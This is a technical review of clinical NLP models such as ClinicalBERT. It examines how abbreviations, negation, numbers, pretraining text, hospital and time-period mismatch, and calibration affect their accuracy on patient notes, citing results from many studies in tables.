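Agrawal and colleagues compared methods for choosing the correct meaning of 41 abbreviations, using notes from four hospitals in Minnesota and sentences from MIMIC-III. In the MIMIC-III test, the correct answers were known because researchers had replaced full phrases with their abbreviations. Without training on the task, ClinicalBERT chose the meaning whose representation was most similar to that of the abbreviation in its sentence.

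| Method | Minnesota notes, accuracy | MIMIC-III, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 31% | 32% |
| Always the most common meaning | 79% | 51% |
| ClinicalBERT, no training on the task | 42% | 40% |
| GPT-3, no training on the task | 86% | not tested |
| PubMedBERT, trained on GPT-3's answers | 90% | 78% |

With pretraining alone, ClinicalBERT barely separated the meanings of abbreviations and did far worse than always guessing the most common meaning. PubMedBERT, which has the same basic design, learned the task well once it had suitable examples, so the encoder itself is not the obstacle. Fine-tuning ClinicalBERT to predict readmission provides no such examples, because the label covers a whole stay and does not indicate what "Pt" meant in any one sentence.

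A developer can also expand abbreviations before another model processes the text. Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026) did this in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis* before matching phrases to entries in a standard medical vocabulary. Expansion raised F1 from 76.6 to 78.8 on clinical notes but lowered it from 47.0 to 46.8 on research abstracts.

The benefit depends on how often the expansions are right. Tang's system chose correctly 96.1% of the time on the Minnesota collection but only 64.5% of the time on a broader set with over 380 abbreviations. It relied on example sentences from MIMIC-III, which had none for 59 of the abbreviations. A wrong expansion can be worse than none because it replaces an ambiguous term with an error that the next model cannot detect.

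### Negation and numbers

Some errors occur without any misspelling. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) introduces CORe, a version of BioBERT pretrained further on patient notes and medical articles. CORe predicts diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and death from the first 512 tokens of an admission note. Doctors examined its predictions for 20 randomly chosen patients.

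CORe usually handled negation correctly but made mistakes with some medical phrasings, such as predicting alcohol dependence from "abstinent from alcohol". Doctors may often write this about patients who used to drink heavily, so the model could have learned a real association and applied it too widely.

CORe also did not predict a higher risk of death for life-threatening vital signs, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C). BERT processes numbers as ordinary tokens, and its design does not encode that 105 is greater than 99. The model has to learn what each value means from examples, and very high temperatures are rare. A test with patients' ages supports this explanation. When van Aken and colleagues varied the age in the 20 notes from 18 to over 90, the predicted risk generally rose with age, but it also peaked at particular ages that had high death rates in the training data.

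Some apparent errors came from the labels. The doctors found that 12 of the 20 records lacked a code for a diagnosis or procedure that the note indicated. In 17 of the records, they considered at least one prediction counted as false to be medically reasonable.

Negation also causes extraction errors. In *Extracting Family History Information From Electronic Health Records*, a BERT-based system extracted ADHD and schizophrenia from a sentence stating no known history of either. An off-the-shelf system made a similar proportion of such errors, so the noisy data used to fine-tune the BERT model are probably not the only cause.

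Moradi and colleagues found the reverse problem in one example. The original two sentences agreed that a heart scan showed a narrowing. After the researchers changed the second sentence to deny the narrowing, ClinicalBERT labelled the pair neutral instead of contradictory.

### Filtering false extractions

Ambiguous abbreviations can cause false extractions with very high predicted probabilities. In *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026) fine-tuned a BERT model to find biomarkers and other details in cancer patients' notes. The model correctly extracted "ER" (estrogen receptor) from a sentence about breast cancer with a probability of 1.0, but it also extracted "ER" from a sentence about a patient with chest pain who went to the emergency room, with a probability of 0.999. These probabilities are so close that no practical cut-off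 could keep the first extraction and remove the second.

Jiwani and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a decision tree, that also uses the probabilities of the surrounding tokens. In the breast cancer sentence, the next word, "positive", had a 4.8% probability of being part of a biomarker name, and "breast carcinoma" had small probabilities too. In the emergency room sentence, every other word had a probability of zero. The tree also uses each token's distance and how close the probabilities of the top classes are.

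They tested the filter on MIMIC-III without retraining either model. The table shows the share of false and correct extractions that each method removed. The cut-off method discards extractions with low probabilities.

| Type of detail | False removed, cut-off | Correct removed, cut-off | False removed, filter | Correct removed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 0% | 6% | 88% | 6% |
| Surgery | 32% | 1% | 55% | 2% |
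| Drug names | 24% | 2% | 47% | 1% |
| Tumour type | 41% | 0% | 87% | 2% |

Another method, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off, did better on surgery, removing 68% of the false extractions and 3% of the correct ones. The test had only 100 to 150 false examples for each type except drugs, and experts had picked false examples that closely resembled real ones. The filter cannot recover anything the first model missed, so it helps with misread abbreviations but not with a misspelled drug the model failed to extract.

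### Are newer models less sensitive?

Larger models seem to be less affected by typos. In the 2026 test of eight model configurations with severe typos, the share of changed decisions fell from 16.0% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 6.0% for one with 9 billion. ClinicalBERT has only about 0.1 billion parameters, but it is a different kind of model, so the trend does not show how it would have performed.

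Newer models also explain clinical shorthand more accurately. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested models on 100 pieces of jargon from MIMIC-IV discharge notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained 96% correctly and Llama 3.3 70B explained 83%, while a group of mostly older open models scored between 38% and 71%. Much of this jargon is rare outside hospitals. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in the MIMIC-IV discharge notes, but the paper estimates that only 12 documents in Dolma, a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in that sense. ClinicalBERT has an advantage here over BioBERT and many larger models because its pretraining text came from the same hospital as these notes.

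Recent systems still lose accuracy on some kinds of noise. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026), lower-case text, brand names, disease abbreviations and drug-class shorthand changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points, but typos in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026) found that ambiguous abbreviations harmed every method tested more than disordered text or missing details did. The results for abbreviations may differ because a standard short form for a disease is much easier to interpret than local shorthand with several possible meanings.

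An older encoder can be at least as robust to noise as a newer generative model. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added typos, similar-sounding words and deletions to tweets and medical abstracts. They compared a fine-tuned BlueBERT with GPT and Llama models given only a few examples in the prompt. BlueBERT's scores improved or fell by less than 5% in 44 of 72 comparisons, against 36 for GPT and 34 for Llama. Deleted words generally did more harm than typos. These inputs were not hospital notes, and the count compares each model with its own score on clean text, so a more stable model is not necessarily more accurate.

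## Comparisons of pretraining text, hospitals and time periods

Misspellings and local abbreviations cause errors partly because a model saw few examples of them in training. Whole notes can be unfamiliar too because of domain mismatch, a difference between the text a model learned from and the text a hospital gives it. The model may have learned from research articles instead of clinical notes, from another hospital's notes, or from notes that are years out of date. These problems can occur together. ClinicalBERT's clinical text covers intensive care patients at one Boston hospital and ends in 2012, so notes written today at an outpatient clinic in Oregon would differ from it in place, period and kind of care.

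### Articles or notes: readmission in New York

The largest comparison of pretraining text comes from NYU Langone, a New York health system with four hospitals. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) pretrained a BERT model, NYUTron, from scratch on 7.25 million of the system's notes. These notes contain 4.1 billion words, about eight times as many as the MIMIC-III notes used to pretrain BlueBERT.

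NYUTron and four other encoders were fine-tuned to predict readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. The others were BERT, BioBERT, GatorTron and a randomly initialized network with BERT's design. GatorTron is a BERT-type model pretrained on general text, research articles, MIMIC-III notes and notes from the University of Florida's health system. Every encoder received at most 512 tokens per note.

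With all 392,336 training notes, GatorTron reached a median AUC of 80.1 and NYUTron 79.9 on notes written after the training period. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.3 and 0.2 points, so the two performed about equally well. BERT and BioBERT, which were pretrained without clinical notes, scored 2.4 to 3.2 points below NYUTron. BioBERT scored about the same as the untrained network, even though it was pretrained on billions of words of research articles.

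That result depends on the very large number of labelled notes, from which even an untrained network can learn a lot about clinical language. NYUTron needed about 10,000 labelled notes to reach an AUC of 75, while the untrained network needed 100,000. In a separate test of clinical concept extraction with at most 310 notes, NYUTron's F1 was 36.8 points above the untrained network's but only 2.1 to 3.7 points above those of the models pretrained without clinical text. Pretraining on general text or articles therefore added more than 30 points to F1 when labels were scarce.

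NYUTron also differs from BioBERT in its vocabulary, which has 50,000 tokens and comes from the NYU notes. Like PubMedBERT's vocabulary, it probably fits more of a note into the window, so part of NYUTron's lead may come from having slightly more text as input.

### Why ICD coding gives a different ranking

Ji and colleagues found no such advantage for clinical notes when they compared encoders on ICD coding of MIMIC-III discharge summaries. The table shows their results using up to 2,500 tokens of each summary and a classifier with separate attention weights for each code. The BioBERT and PubMedBERT versions in the table were pretrained on full articles as well as abstracts.

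| Model | Medical text in pretraining | 50 codes, micro F1 | 50 codes, micro AUC | All codes, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 50.8 | 86.3 | 44.1 |
| BioBERT | articles | 66.0 | 91.7 | 47.0 |
| PubMedBERT | articles | 68.1 | 90.8 | 44.5 |
| BlueBERT | articles and notes | 65.6 | 92.0 | 42.5 |
| ClinicalBERT | articles and notes | 64.8 | 91.6 | 46.6 |

PubMedBERT has the best F1 on the 50 frequent codes, 3.3 points above ClinicalBERT, but BioBERT leads on the full set. BlueBERT is slightly ahead on AUC, where PubMedBERT is the weakest of the four medical models. Some of PubMedBERT's F1 lead may therefore come from where its probabilities fall relative to the cut-off.

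The ranking also changes with small choices in the set-up. With the plain classifier from the truncation experiments, BioBERT led PubMedBERT by 1.4 points. BioBERT pretrained on abstracts alone scored 64.8, the same as ClinicalBERT, and a version of ClinicalBERT pretrained only on discharge summaries scored 65.9, almost the same as the full-article BioBERT. BERT's score is uncertain, because Ji and colleagues report 50.8 in one table and 54.2 in another for what appears to be the same set-up. On the frequent codes, the gap between BERT and the medical models is far larger than these variations, but the gaps among the medical models are not.

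The difference between the tasks probably explains part of the disagreement with the New York results. An ICD code often depends on the name of a disease or procedure, and such names are common in research articles. Readmission may depend more on how a nurse or doctor describes a patient's condition and circumstances, in wording that rarely appears in journals.

The amount of labelled data explains another part. The 50-code task has only about a fiftieth as many labelled notes as the New York data. Good pretraining should matter more when labels are scarce, which fits BERT's large deficit here. The shortage of labels does not explain why ClinicalBERT failed to beat BioBERT, since Jiang and colleagues found that clinical pretraining helped most under those conditions.

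The source of the notes is a more likely reason. NYUTron's pretraining used over three times as many notes as ClinicalBERT's, in passages four times as long. ClinicalBERT did not perform best even though the test notes came from the same Boston hospital as its pretraining text, which should have helped it. MIMIC-III may be too small to add much to BioBERT for this task.

Ji and colleagues also converted the summaries to lower case and removed numbers and punctuation. This made the input less like real notes and ClinicalBERT's pretraining text. It probably did little harm to PubMedBERT, which ignores case.

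### Outpatient notes

Turchin, Masharsky and Zitnik (2022), in *Comparison of BERT implementations for natural language processing of narrative medical documents*, fine-tuned and tested BERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT (Huang) on outpatient notes from Mass General Brigham, a health system in eastern Massachusetts, so their test data did not come from MIMIC. The notes averaged about 320 to 390 words, and the models processed them in overlapping chunks of 500 tokens, so no text was lost to the length limit.

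The models had to detect whether a note recorded past weight-loss surgery or a discussion of it, a patient's refusal of statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), and current or past tobacco use. The researchers trained each model once on all the training notes and once on only the notes with related keywords, such as "gastric" or "smok". The table gives macro F1 on separate test notes.

| Task | Training notes | BERT | BioBERT | ClinicalBERT (Huang) |
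|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery | all | 71.8 | 76.7 | 67.4 |
| Weight-loss surgery | with keywords | 73.5 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Refusal of statins | all | 85.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 |
| Refusal of statins | with keywords | 46.6 | 49.7 | 77.0 |
| Tobacco use | all | 75.6 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Tobacco use | with keywords | 66.7 | 79.2 | 73.6 |

Turchin and colleagues average all six rows and get 76.1 for ClinicalBERT (Huang), 73.5 for BioBERT and 69.9 for BERT. They conclude that both medical models are better than BERT but neither is clearly better than the other.

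ClinicalBERT (Huang), the model pretrained on clinical notes, has the highest overall average but comes last in the rows that use all training notes, where BERT averages 77.6, BioBERT 77.0 and ClinicalBERT 73.9. Its overall lead comes entirely from the keyword rows, especially the one on statins. In that row, BERT marked every note that passed the keyword filter as a refusal and BioBERT marked none. Only 24 test notes contained a refusal. Those two results look like failed training runs and are weak evidence about pretraining text.

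ClinicalBERT (Huang) was pretrained on intensive care notes, while the test data came from a different kind of care. Turchin and colleagues suggest that intensive care notes contain little about weight-loss surgery or cholesterol, so the model may have learned few of the relevant terms. They also found that recall was lower than precision in 27 of 36 comparisons, possibly because the training notes did not include every abbreviation, misspelling or indirect phrase for a concept.

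### Models of the same size with different text

The clearest evidence for pretraining on clinical notes comes from models that share a design. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 models on three tasks: MedNLI, answering questions about radiology reports (RadQA), and identifying sentences in discharge summaries that contain follow-up instructions (CLIP). The first three models in the table are all a larger form of BERT with 345 million parameters. PubMedGPT is a generative model with 2.7 billion.

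| Model | Main pretraining text | MedNLI, accuracy | RadQA, F1 | CLIP, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | general text | 85.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| GatorTron | clinical notes, mostly from Florida | 88.3 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | articles and MIMIC-III notes | 90.0 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
| PubMedGPT | articles | 87.0 | 69.8 | 66.6 |

Both models pretrained on clinical notes beat RoBERTa-large in every column, although RoBERTa-large was pretrained with more computation than either. PubMedGPT is nearly eight times their size and scored about ten points higher than GatorTron on questions from the US medical licensing exam, but it scored lower on all three measures here. Medical knowledge and the ability to interpret a clinical note are evidently different skills, and pretraining on articles mainly develops the first.

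Lehman's group also pretrained T5, a model that both encodes and generates text, on MIMIC notes. Among the 220-million-parameter versions, the general one scored 66.2 on RadQA, one that continued from it scored 68.9, and one pretrained on notes from scratch scored 71.0. ClinicalBERT, which also continued from an existing model, might have done better if pretrained from scratch, though the from-scratch T5 processed three times as many clinical tokens as the continued one, and Lehman and colleagues suspect the continued one had a poor learning rate.

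MIMIC text took about 12% more tokens with T5's general vocabulary than with the new one, which is the same size but built from clinical notes. A 512-token window would therefore hold about 12% more of a note with the clinical vocabulary. ClinicalBERT kept BERT's vocabulary, so it did not get this gain.

On RadQA and CLIP, Lehman and colleagues found the widest gap between clinical and non-clinical models when they used 5% or 10% of the labelled data, and the gap narrowed as they added more. This agrees with the New York results. However, all three tasks use MIMIC text, which gave most of the clinical models an advantage they would lose at another hospital. The researchers did not test long text.

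### From one hospital to another

Jiang and colleagues' comparison of NYUTron and GatorTron also tests whether pretraining on notes from a different health system is good enough. With 1,000 labelled notes, NYUTron had a higher AUC than GatorTron at predicting readmission at NYU. The lead disappeared as the number of labelled notes grew, and with all of them GatorTron was 0.3 points ahead. Results with 1,000 labelled notes varied between runs by as much as nine points for some models, so the size of NYUTron's early lead is uncertain.

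They then compared two of NYU Langone's four hospitals, one in Manhattan and one in Brooklyn. They pretrained one model on notes from Manhattan, one on notes from Brooklyn and one on notes from all four hospitals. They fine-tuned each model on readmission data from Manhattan or Brooklyn and tested it at both. At both hospitals, fine-tuning on local notes gave a higher AUC than fine-tuning on the other hospital's notes, whatever notes the model was pretrained on. The model pretrained on notes from all four hospitals did best at both sites.

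This is good evidence for local fine-tuning, but the hospitals belong to one health system and probably share software and templates, so differences between unrelated hospitals could be larger. Jiang and colleagues recommend that hospitals with limited computing power take an already pretrained model, preferably one trained on a lot of clinical text, and fine-tune it on their own notes. NYUTron's pretraining took three weeks on 24 GPUs, while each fine-tuning run took six hours on eight.

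Zitu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events*, tested ClinicalBERT across unrelated hospitals without fine-tuning it on local notes. The task was to decide whether a sentence says that a drug caused a side effect. One data set came from 505 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, and the other from 1,394 notes on 47 cancer patients at Ohio State University. The input was only the text from the drug name to the side effect, so truncation did not affect the results.

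ClinicalBERT scored an F1 of 87 when trained and tested on the Boston data, but 74 when trained on the Boston data and tested on the Ohio data. When trained on the Ohio data and tested on the Boston data, it scored 78. The four other methods scored lower in both transfers, with F1 scores of 55 to 72 on the Ohio data and 61 to 73 on the Boston data.

The 13-point fall overstates the effect of unfamiliar text, because about 61% of the Boston examples were true side effects, compared with 21% in Ohio. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of the true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others at both hospitals. Its precision would be 87% in Boston but only 54% in Ohio, and its F1 would fall from 86 to 66 even though it judged sentences equally well at both.

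The labelling rules also differed. The Ohio annotators looked for words that stated a cause, while the Boston rules linked a side effect to the closest drug. The two Ohio annotators agreed with each other at an F-score of only 71, so no model could be expected to score close to 100 on their labels.

British notes differ more visibly from the Boston ones. *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Schofield and colleagues, 2024) gives examples including "#" for a broken bone, "bds" for twice a day, and "A&E" for the emergency department ("ED" in American notes). A model pretrained on MIMIC may have seen "#" mainly as a number sign.

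Taylor and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa separately on MIMIC-III, notes from a mental health service in Oxford, and safety incident reports from across England's National Health Service. Each round used about 250,000 documents and took a few hours on one GPU. ClinicalBERT did slightly worse than their MIMIC-III version of RoBERTa at assigning Boston patients to a medical department. It trailed the Oxford version by more at identifying which mental health team had accepted an Oxford patient.

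Local pretraining helped less once the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. On the Oxford team task, it raised macro F1 from 42.3 to 55.2 when they trained only the added classifier, but from 76.6 to 77.9 when they also trained the encoder. On the five tasks with room to improve, local pretraining added between 0.5 and 3.6 points after full fine-tuning. A hospital with several thousand labelled notes can therefore get most of the benefit of local pretraining from fine-tuning alone, but a hospital with very few labels cannot.

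### Notes from a later period

A random test set doesn't show how a model's performance changes over time, because its notes come from the same years as the training notes. Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron on a random tenth of the readmission data from January 2011 to May 2021, and on notes from June to December 2021. Its AUC was 84.13% on the random set and 80.2% on the later notes.

A four-point drop in AUC means that the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose by a quarter, from about 16% to 20%. In a live trial from January to April 2022, the AUC was 78.7%. Jiang and colleagues also report that performance fluctuated from month to month and varied between hospital departments and patient groups, but they leave the causes to future work.

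Some of the drop may come from overlap between the training data and the random test set rather than from changes in medicine or writing habits. Most of the readmission notes were also in NYUTron's pretraining text, which covered 2011 to 2020, so the model had probably processed many of the random test notes before, though without their labels, and none of the notes from late 2021. Some patients also have more than one note, since the data contain 506,740 notes from 413,845 patients. If the random split put one of a patient's stays in the training set and another in the test set, the model could have learned something about that patient from the training notes. Either effect would raise the random test score above what a hospital should expect in use.

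Pretraining text also becomes outdated. ClinicalBERT's clinical text contains nothing about COVID-19 or drugs that came into use after 2012. The Ohio notes in Zitu's study concern newer cancer drugs such as nivolumab and pembrolizumab, which US regulators approved in 2014, yet ClinicalBERT did better on these notes than the other methods. It may have relied more on the wording between the drug and the side effect than on the drug's name, or the articles used to pretrain BioBERT may have covered the newer drugs. A task that depends on knowing what a new drug treats would be a harder test.

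### BioClinical ModernBERT's wider mix of text

Sounack and colleagues tried to reduce dependence on one hospital by pretraining BioClinical ModernBERT on 20 clinical data sets and 50.7 billion tokens of research articles. The clinical sets include radiology reports from Korea, pathology reports from Australia and simulated consultations from Canada and the UK. The table groups the clinical sets by size.

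| Clinical text | Tokens, millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV | 2,813 | 97.6% |
| CheXpert Plus (US chest X-ray reports) | 61 | 2.1% |
| The other 17 data sets | 10 | 0.3% |

Data sets entirely from outside the United States total less than one million tokens, about 0.03% of the total text. Sounack and colleagues acknowledge that MIMIC's share limits the diversity of their text. BioClinical ModernBERT's higher scores are therefore unlikely to come mainly from training on other hospitals' notes.

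The added data sets could matter more for names and dates. MIMIC's notes have placeholders where these details were, so a model pretrained on them alone rarely sees a realistic name in a clinical sentence. Sounack and colleagues left the placeholders unfilled and added collections such as CheXpert Plus, whose curators had replaced the real details with invented ones.

They then tested the models on finding personal details in nursing notes from MIMIC-II, an earlier release from the same Boston hospital, using a version with realistic substitutes for those details. BioClinical ModernBERT reached an F1 of 82.7, compared with 78.3 for ModernBERT without medical pretraining and 74.2 for ClinicalBERT. This fits their explanation, but Clinical-Longformer scored 82.3 even though its only clinical pretraining text came from MIMIC-III, so a model pretrained on text with placeholders can still do well.

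Clinical ModernBERT, which was also trained on MIMIC notes, scored only 44.4. The low score is more likely to come from a problem in fine-tuning than from the placeholders, because the same model scored highest at finding identifying details in the test by Lee and colleagues.

The order of the pretraining text also affected the results. BioClinical ModernBERT learned from articles and notes together in the first phase, and from notes alone in the second. Sounack and colleagues trained another version on articles alone in the second phase, and it did consistently worse on their tests. This version had already been trained on all the clinical notes in the first phase, so the experiment does not show how a model with no clinical text would have done.

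The smaller BioClinical ModernBERT lost little medical knowledge when its pretraining ended with a phase on clinical notes. On a task that uses research abstracts, it scored 90.2 after the first phase and 89.9 after the second. ClinicalBERT, which had no articles mixed into its clinical pretraining, scored 88.3 on the same task, compared with 89.5 for BioBERT.

Only one of Sounack and colleagues' five tests measures performance at an unfamiliar hospital. It uses 1,008 sentences from chest X-ray reports at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, in which the models had to mark findings and how they had changed. Two of the other tests use notes from the Boston hospital, one uses research abstracts, and one uses sample transcripts from a collection that was also in BioClinical ModernBERT's pretraining text.

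All ten models scored between 93.7 and 95.2 on the Seattle sentences. BioBERT reached 94.9, ClinicalBERT 95.0 and BioClinical ModernBERT 95.1, so neither clinical pretraining nor a wider mix of sources made a visible difference. Radiologists describe chest X-rays in short, fairly standard sentences, so local writing habits are unlikely to cause many errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle long discharge summaries from Seattle.

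## Measurements of confidence and calibration

F1 and AUC measure how well a model separates patients, but not whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Clinicians who act on predicted risks need them to be accurate. Truncation, misspellings and unfamiliar text could distort ClinicalBERT's probabilities. Even when the probabilities are correct on average, truncation can cause the model to miss patients it should identify.

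### Calibration error

As Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) explain in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, when a well-calibrated model makes predictions with 90% confidence, 90% of them should be correct. Researchers usually summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − f_b|

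Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, N is the total number of patients, p_b is the average predicted probability in the bin, and f_b is the share of its patients who had the outcome. For example, suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of readmission for 200 patients, and 20% of them return to the hospital. It predicts a 5% risk for another 800 patients, and 7% return. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036, so the predicted risks differ from the observed rates by 3.6 percentage points on average.

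BERT models can do well on this measure. Ulmer and colleagues found that they generally had lower calibration errors than LSTMs on English, Danish and Finnish text. However, more training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse on unfamiliar text, which included tweets and, for Finnish, hospital records. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models estimated the probability that a report contained an error. Those with at least six layers had an ECE of about 0.03, while a four-layer version had an ECE of 0.165. The larger models put most of their predictions close to 0 or 1, so their ECE mainly measures whether near-certain predictions are right and is a poor guide to calibration in the middle of the range.

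### A calibrated model that misses patients

Suppose a hospital runs a model that truncates its input on 1,000 notes, and 100 of the patients return within 30 days. In 60 of the notes, a decisive finding comes after the cut, and 40 of those 60 patients return. If the text before the cut looks alike in all 1,000 notes, the model can do no better than give every patient the average risk of 10%. Exactly 10% of patients return, so the model's ECE is zero.

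A model that processed the whole notes would give the 60 patients a risk of 40/60, or 67%, and the other 940 a risk of 60/940, or 6%. Its ECE would also be zero. The table compares the two models, assuming the hospital flags patients with a risk of 20% or more. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better.

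| Measure | Truncated notes | Whole notes |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.070 |
| AUC | 50% | 69% |
| Patients flagged | 0 | 60 |
| Readmissions among them | 0 | 40 |

A lower threshold would not help the model. At 7%, the threshold Jiang and colleagues chose for NYUTron, the truncated model would flag all 1,000 patients.

Recalibration would not help either. Standard methods such as temperature scaling fit a formula that turns each score into a better-calibrated one, so all 1,000 patients, who have the same score, would get the same new score. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rescaling a fixed model's output cannot by itself correct errors that come from missing evidence.

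The problem shows up when the hospital groups the notes by length. Suppose the 60 notes are all among the 300 longest. About 55 of those 300 patients return, or 18%, compared with 6% of the other 700. The model's 10% prediction is too low for the long notes and too high for the rest, but the errors cancel out in the overall average. Good average calibration can hide the effect of truncation, so developers need to check errors separately for each range of note lengths.

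This check detects the problem but does not fix it. If the developer raised the prediction for long notes to 18%, the model would still flag nobody at a 20% threshold, because only the missing text distinguishes the 60 patients from the other 240 with long notes.

The openings of real notes differ, so a real truncated model would do better than this one. The same reasoning applies to any group of patients whose note openings the model cannot distinguish.

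### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A system can also abstain, leaving its least certain cases to a person. The simplest rule ranks cases by how close the predicted probability is to 50%. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that abstention works only as well as the uncertainty estimate it uses.

The truncated model in the example assigns the same risk to all 1,000 patients. If a doctor could review 60 cases, the model could only pick them at random, and about six of those patients would return. A model given the whole notes would pick the 60 patients with the decisive finding, 40 of whom return.

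Abstention has helped to varying degrees on real data. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, fine-tuned encoders including GatorTron and Clinical-Longformer on several tasks. They scored each method of estimating uncertainty by how much the remaining predictions improved as the system set aside up to half the cases. A score of 0 is no better than setting cases aside at random, and 1 is the best possible. The table shows three of the tasks, with the best version of each method where there were several.

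| Uncertainty estimate | Death (MIMIC-III) | Diagnosis (outpatient visits) | 50 ICD codes (MIMIC-IV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Repeated runs with random parts switched off | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Distance from the training notes | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| HUQ-2, which combines two kinds of estimate | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The researchers' own method, HUQ-2, combines uncertainty from ambiguous cases with uncertainty from unfamiliar ones. It was the best of the four methods for ICD coding but not for predicting death. Estimating uncertainty from repeated runs was worse than random for ICD coding. A developer therefore has to test uncertainty estimates on the task at hand.

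One result for predicting death looks like an error. Ranking by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, scored −0.27, while ranking by the highest probability scored 0.38. With only two possible outcomes, the two measures put patients in the same order, so they should have scored the same.

On the outpatient data, an earlier version of the method raised accuracy by 15% when the system set aside the 40% of visits it was least sure of, but doctors would have to handle those visits themselves. In ICD coding, Vazhentsev and colleagues also let the system abstain on individual codes instead of whole notes. Setting aside 10% of these decisions improved F1, but setting aside more lowered it sharply. They attribute this drop to poorly calibrated probabilities, since a single cut-off for all codes removed too many correct ones.

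*MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports about faulty medical devices, also tested how well models decide which cases to pass to a person. Fine-tuned models were the most reliable, but their calibration still needed much improvement. Asking a generative model to state its own confidence worked poorly.

### Confident predictions of death

A model can also be confidently wrong about patients whose notes it has. In *When BERT Fails*, Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff (2022) predicted which of 1,362 MIMIC-III patients would die. All the patients had had a type of heart attack and stayed in the hospital for more than eight days, and 178 of them died. For each day, the researchers ran each type of note through ClinicalBERT without fine-tuning it and trained a small classifier on the CLS token's output. They repeated this on 100 different splits of the data.

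With notes from the first day alone, the classifier correctly predicted 77% of the deaths but also predicted death for 55% of the survivors. With notes from all eight days, these figures were 78% and 57%, so a week of additional notes hardly helped. Only about 17% of the patients predicted to die died, compared with 13% of all patients.

The errors were concentrated in 318 survivors, about a quarter of the total, for whom the classifier nearly always predicted death with very high confidence. Compared with the rest of the cohort, these patients' stays were ten times as likely to be readmissions and 35% longer, and the patients had eight times as many readmissions in the following 30 days. They also had more nursing notes, with different content, especially later in the stay.

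Garcia-Agundez and Eickhoff suspect a confounder, something in the notes that is associated with death in the training data but doesn't indicate that a particular patient will die. They left identifying it to future work. One candidate is language about long-term illness. The notes of patients who are often readmitted probably mention earlier admissions and chronic disease, and so do the notes of many patients who die.

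Some of the confidence probably comes from the training data, which the researchers balanced so that half of the patients had died, compared with 13% in the full group. A classifier calibrated on balanced data will overstate the risk in the full group. To correct this, a developer can multiply the predicted odds of death by 178/1,184, the ratio of deaths to survivors. A predicted risk of 50% then becomes 13%, and 90% becomes 58%. This correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the balancing would not explain why the classifier ranked this group of survivors so high.

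Truncation could also have contributed, because a full day of nursing notes can exceed 512 tokens. The researchers do not report how they handled longer text. The lack of fine-tuning is another likely cause.

### Training a model to know when it is uncertain

In *CURA* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to correct overconfidence during training. They used ClinicalBERT, ClinicalBERT (Huang) and BioGPT, a generative model pretrained on research articles, to predict five outcomes from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The data covered about 323,000 hospital stays for two of the outcomes and 142,000 for the other three.

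The method fine-tunes each model in the usual way, freezes it, then trains 32 small classifiers on top and averages their predictions. The classifiers' training objective has two added terms. One penalises predictions that are certain and wrong, or uncertain and right. The other pulls each patient's prediction towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 training patients whose notes the model represents most similarly.

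The second addition changes the training targets only slightly. For a patient who died, the usual target is 1, and if 10% of similar patients died, the second addition lowers it to about 0.996. In tests with BioGPT, most of the improvement in log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors, came from the first addition.

The table shows the results for ClinicalBERT. "Before" refers to the same 32 classifiers without the two additions. The fifth column, calculated from how often each outcome occurred, is the Brier score of a model that gives every patient the average risk.

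| Outcome | Share of stays | Brier score before | Brier score with CURA | Brier score of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.138 | 0.116 | 0.017 |
| Intensive care for over a day | 2.50% | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.120 | 0.100 | 0.007 |

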